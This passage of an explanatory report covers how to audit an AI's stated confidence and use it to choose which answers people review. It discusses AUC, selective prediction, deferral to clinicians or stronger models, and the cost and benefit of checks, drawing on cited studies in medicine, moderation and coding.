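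In this model, 70 catches correspond to an AUC of about 0.87, the top of the usual range for stated confidence in the tests described earlier. The audit gives up slightly fewer catches than in the example. When the confidence is useless, and the reviewer most needs to know that, the audit gives up none.

An audit is worth doing only if its result would change a decision. For a single batch, the reviewer might respond to the result by holding back the 800 unchecked answers or asking for more time. If neither is possible, all 200 checks should go to the least confident answers. The case for an audit is stronger when a similar batch arrives every week, because replacing a confidence signal with an AUC of 0.6 with one of 0.8 would catch 27 more errors in each batch. One sample of 50 measures the AUC only to within about 0.24, but combining ten weekly samples narrows this to about 0.08.

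Even a precise AUC may not show which signal works best when a reviewer can check only a few answers. Gulati and Wunder (2026) prove in *Auditing the Judge* that the AUC reflects the average share of errors caught over every possible number of checks, from none to all. They compared two signals on school mathematics problems: a model's probability that its own answer was right, and a probe that read the model's internal activity. They could not establish a difference in AUC, but when a reviewer could check only 5% of the answers, the probe caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors. An auditor should therefore also report how many errors a signal catches for the number of answers the reviewer can check.

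### How well low confidence finds errors

Using a model's stated confidence to choose which answers to check worked very well in some tests and hardly better than choosing at random in others. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Confidence-based Check Set Selection*, dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson (2025) had models sort tweets about disasters, then sent the 20% with the lowest stated confidence to a reviewer. GPT-4o sorted 92% of the tweets about wildfires in Canada correctly. Checking the least confident fifth raised this to 99%, compared with 94% for a random fifth, so the reviewer caught nearly nine-tenths of the errors. For the smaller GPT-4o mini, on tweets about an earthquake in California, checking the least confident fifth raised accuracy from 74% to 80%, compared with 79% for a random fifth. These figures assume that the reviewer never makes a mistake, which dela Cruz and colleagues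 acknowledge is too optimistic.

Confident errors are the main obstacle. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, asked three small open models questions about company accounts and repeated each question eight times. When all eight attempts agreed with the original answer, that answer was still wrong 15% to 23% of the time. These unanimous errors made up nearly two-thirds of the errors from one model, Qwen3-8B. Checking the 20% of answers that the model rated least likely to be true caught 37% of its errors, and using a probe of its internal activity to choose which answers to check caught 45%. No method could have caught more than about two-thirds, because 30% of the answers were wrong and the reviewer could check only 20%.

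Checks can also improve the ranking as they accumulate. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (Oni, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. GPT-5-mini judged whether each change of drugs began a new line of treatment, which researchers need to know when they compare patients. The model rated its confidence at 8 or more out of 10 for 96% of the changes, so its ratings were of little use for finding its mistakes.

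Oni and colleagues replaced these ratings with a record of how clinicians had ruled on similar cases. If clinicians have checked n decisions of a certain kind and overturned e of them, the estimated chance that the next one is wrong is

(e + 4π) / (n + 4)

Here π is an initial estimate based on how consistently clinicians treat that kind of change. If π is 20% and clinicians have overturned 3 of 10 similar decisions, the updated estimate is 3.8/14, or 27%. The method then sends the patients with the least reliable decisions to clinicians, adds the clinicians' rulings to the record, and repeats.

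The researchers simulated how many patients clinicians would have to review before no more than 5% of the whole group had an uncorrected error:

| How the method chose patients for review | Share reviewed |
|---|---|
| At random | 82% |
| Lowest stated confidence | 62% |
| Lowest confidence based on clinicians' rulings | 45% |
| Perfect knowledge of which patients had errors | 30% |

In this simulation, each check corrected a patient's record and showed how far to trust similar decisions. The method also estimated how many errors remained. This estimate was cautious, typically falling to 5% only after clinicians had reviewed 56% of the patients, when the true figure was 2.1%. The simulation covered one disease and one model, and it treated the clinicians' rulings as correct.

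### Letting software act on the confidence

In selective prediction, software accepts an AI's answer if the AI's confidence is above a cut-off and withholds it otherwise. With deferral, the software passes withheld cases to a person or a stronger model. Either way, users don't have to interpret a percentage. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a classifier should reject a case instead of risking an error, and to later work by El-Yaniv and Wiener on the trade-off between error rate and the share of cases accepted.

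A developer who wants at least 75% of accepted answers to be right can grade a set of answers and choose the lowest confidence cut-off that achieves this, as *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) does. The gain depends on how well the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. In *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a model got 62 of 100 problems right, and a confidence score fitted to graded answers had an AUC of 0.83. Of the 50 answers with the highest scores, 47 were right, compared with 15 of the other 50. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports a smaller benefit from having a model check its own work. When the software accepted 80% of the answers on a science test, the error rate was 27% with self-checking and 37% with average token probability. On questions about common misconceptions, the rates were 40% and 44%.

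Deferral to people has a longer history in medical imaging. In *Enhancing diagnostic accuracy of medical AI systems via selective deferral to clinicians*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) proposed CoDoC, a system that learns when an AI is likely to read a scan more accurately than a clinician, and when to leave the case to the clinician. Google DeepMind (2023) describes the setting as hypothetical. CoDoC compares the AI with the person who would replace it, which matters because a clinician may do even worse on scans that are hard for the AI. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists were bad at combining an AI's probabilities with their own judgement, a problem that CoDoC also avoids.

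In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Roy, Sossavi and Molière review later work and conclude that using AI to sort cases consistently halves radiologists' workload without missing more cancers. Replacing the second of two human readers with AI may save less work, because somebody still has to settle the disagreements.

A stronger model can replace the human reviewer. *From Deferral to Learning* (2025) cites earlier work in which passing on only the uncertain questions reduced use of the strongest model by up to 82.5%. But *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that this can't fix errors that both models make, and that different language models' errors overlap substantially. The first model's confident errors also never reach the stronger model.

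Auditing stated confidence matters as much when software acts on it as when a person does. If the reviewer can check exactly 200 answers, only the ranking of answers by confidence matters, so poor calibration does no harm. But calibration matters a great deal if the software accepts every answer above a fixed probability. If a developer trusted the stated confidence of the example system from the first section and set the cut-off at 85%, the software would accept all the answers marked 90%. The developer would expect one in ten of those answers to be wrong, but the actual rate would be one in four.

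Once a system uses a confidence cut-off to decide which answers to accept, errors in the accepted answers can go unnoticed. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) notes that a system gets feedback on whether an answer was right only if it defers that answer to an expert. Its method therefore defers more often at first to gather evidence, while accounting for the queue this creates. After the cut-off is set, the operator should still check a random sample of accepted answers and compare how often the system defers for different groups of users. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) warns that a single cut-off can lead to more deferrals in some languages, which may leave their speakers waiting longer.

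### What a check is worth

Quick checks can make an audit unnecessary. The programmer from earlier gains 1 unit (10 minutes) from a fix that works and loses 4 from one that fails. Testing a fix before using it takes two minutes, or 0.2 units. If the test is always accurate, testing a fix that has probability p of working gains the programmer p − 0.2 units on average. Testing is better than ignoring the fix if p is above 20%, and better than using it untested if p is below 95%.

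The programmer should therefore test every fix from the example system, whether "90%" means 90% or 75%. The 650 working fixes gain 650 units and testing uses up 200, leaving 450, compared with 0 from using the calibration table alone. If each test took 8 minutes or more, though, testing would never be worthwhile, because either using the fix untested or ignoring it would always be at least as good.

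Human reviewers also make mistakes. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, gives a rule for deciding when to review an answer instead of accepting it. If the answer has probability q of being right, an error costs L, a review costs c and the result is still wrong with probability r after the review, then reviewing is better when

q < 1 − r − c/L

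With L = 4, c = 0.2 and r = 0.10, answers that are less than 85% likely to be right are worth reviewing. This rule requires calibrated probabilities, so a developer needs an audit before using it to choose which answers to review.

A study of content moderation illustrates how much the cost of reviewing matters. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, put the cost of a review at 64% of the cost of an error, so reviewing pays only if more than 64% of the reviewed decisions are wrong. They tested GPT-4o mini on about 900 decisions, of which 150 were wrong. Their accuracy figures imply the following:

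| What triggered a review | Reviews | Errors caught | Share of reviewed decisions that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low token probability | 339 | about 119 | 35% |
| Low score from a model fitted to graded decisions | 148 | about 105 | 71% |

By this standard, choosing what to review by token probability wasted money, while using the fitted score saved a little. Bachar and colleagues report a much larger saving, with the total cost falling from $127 with no reviews to $38 with the fitted score. But their formula credits each caught error twice, because it leaves the error's cost out of the total and then subtracts it. If each caught error is credited once, the fitted score reduces the total cost by about 7%. The graded decisions were still valuable because they let reviewers catch nearly as many errors with fewer than half the reviews.

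Some errors are also easier to correct than others. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) created 720 answers, half of them wrong, and simulated a reviewer who could check 144. When the reviewer checked the answers most likely to be wrong, nearly all of them were wrong, but only about 43 had errors that could be corrected from the available evidence, such as a wrong number copied from a table. Also considering how serious and how easy to correct the errors were raised this to about 102, but left more of the serious errors unchecked because many of them were hard to correct. A reviewer who can withhold a wrong answer instead of correcting it may prefer to look for serious errors.

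### The number of answers, and the reviewer's ability

An audit becomes more valuable as people use more answers, whereas each check improves only one answer. Suppose an expert has time to grade 400 of the example system's "90%" answers, and the programmers who use the system take its confidence at face value. About 100 of the 400 are wrong. Replacing a failed fix with a working one turns a loss of 4 into a gain of 1, so correcting them all is worth 500 units. A calibration table based on the same 400 grades is worth 0.15 units for each later answer, if programmers use it correctly. The table therefore becomes as valuable as the corrections after about 3,300 later answers.

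Real users may respond much less fully. In the Singapore experiments, people who got a notice and feedback gained only about a sixth of what they could have by adjusting correctly. At that rate, it would take about 20,000 answers for the table to be worth as much as correcting the errors. For a user who loses 2 units from a wrong answer, the table is worth nothing however many answers there are, but correcting the 100 errors is still worth 300 units.

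When a user has only a few high-stakes decisions to make, checking every answer is usually best. An audit precise enough for a user who needs 99% reliability takes thousands of graded answers, so someone with only 200 such decisions is better off checking those 200 answers. Checking everything is also the surest way to catch confident errors, which a reviewer who looks only at low-confidence answers will miss. If the AI's confidence barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, an audit can show users that they should ignore it, but can't help them find the wrong answers.

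At the other extreme, Bachar and colleagues describe moderation systems that decide whether to trust a model billions of times a day. Suppose a system gives a million answers and 100,000 of them are wrong. A reviewer who checked 200 answers and found an error every time would remove 0.2% of the errors. If the reviewer checked 200 randomly chosen answers instead, they would estimate the overall error rate at between about 6% and 14%, which could be enough to decide whether to use the system at all.

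Checking also fails when the reviewer can't reliably judge the answers. By Lonkar's rule, if an AI is right 98% of the time and a reviewer's final answers are right 95% of the time, reviewing makes things worse even if it takes no time or money. The experts who set the physics problems for GPT-6 Astra came close to this, because errors in their own solutions made some of its right answers look wrong. An audit that relied on those experts' grades would have the same problem. A second model's probabilities, like those in *Proxy Confidence*, can suggest which answers to check more closely, but somebody still has to be able to tell whether those answers are right.
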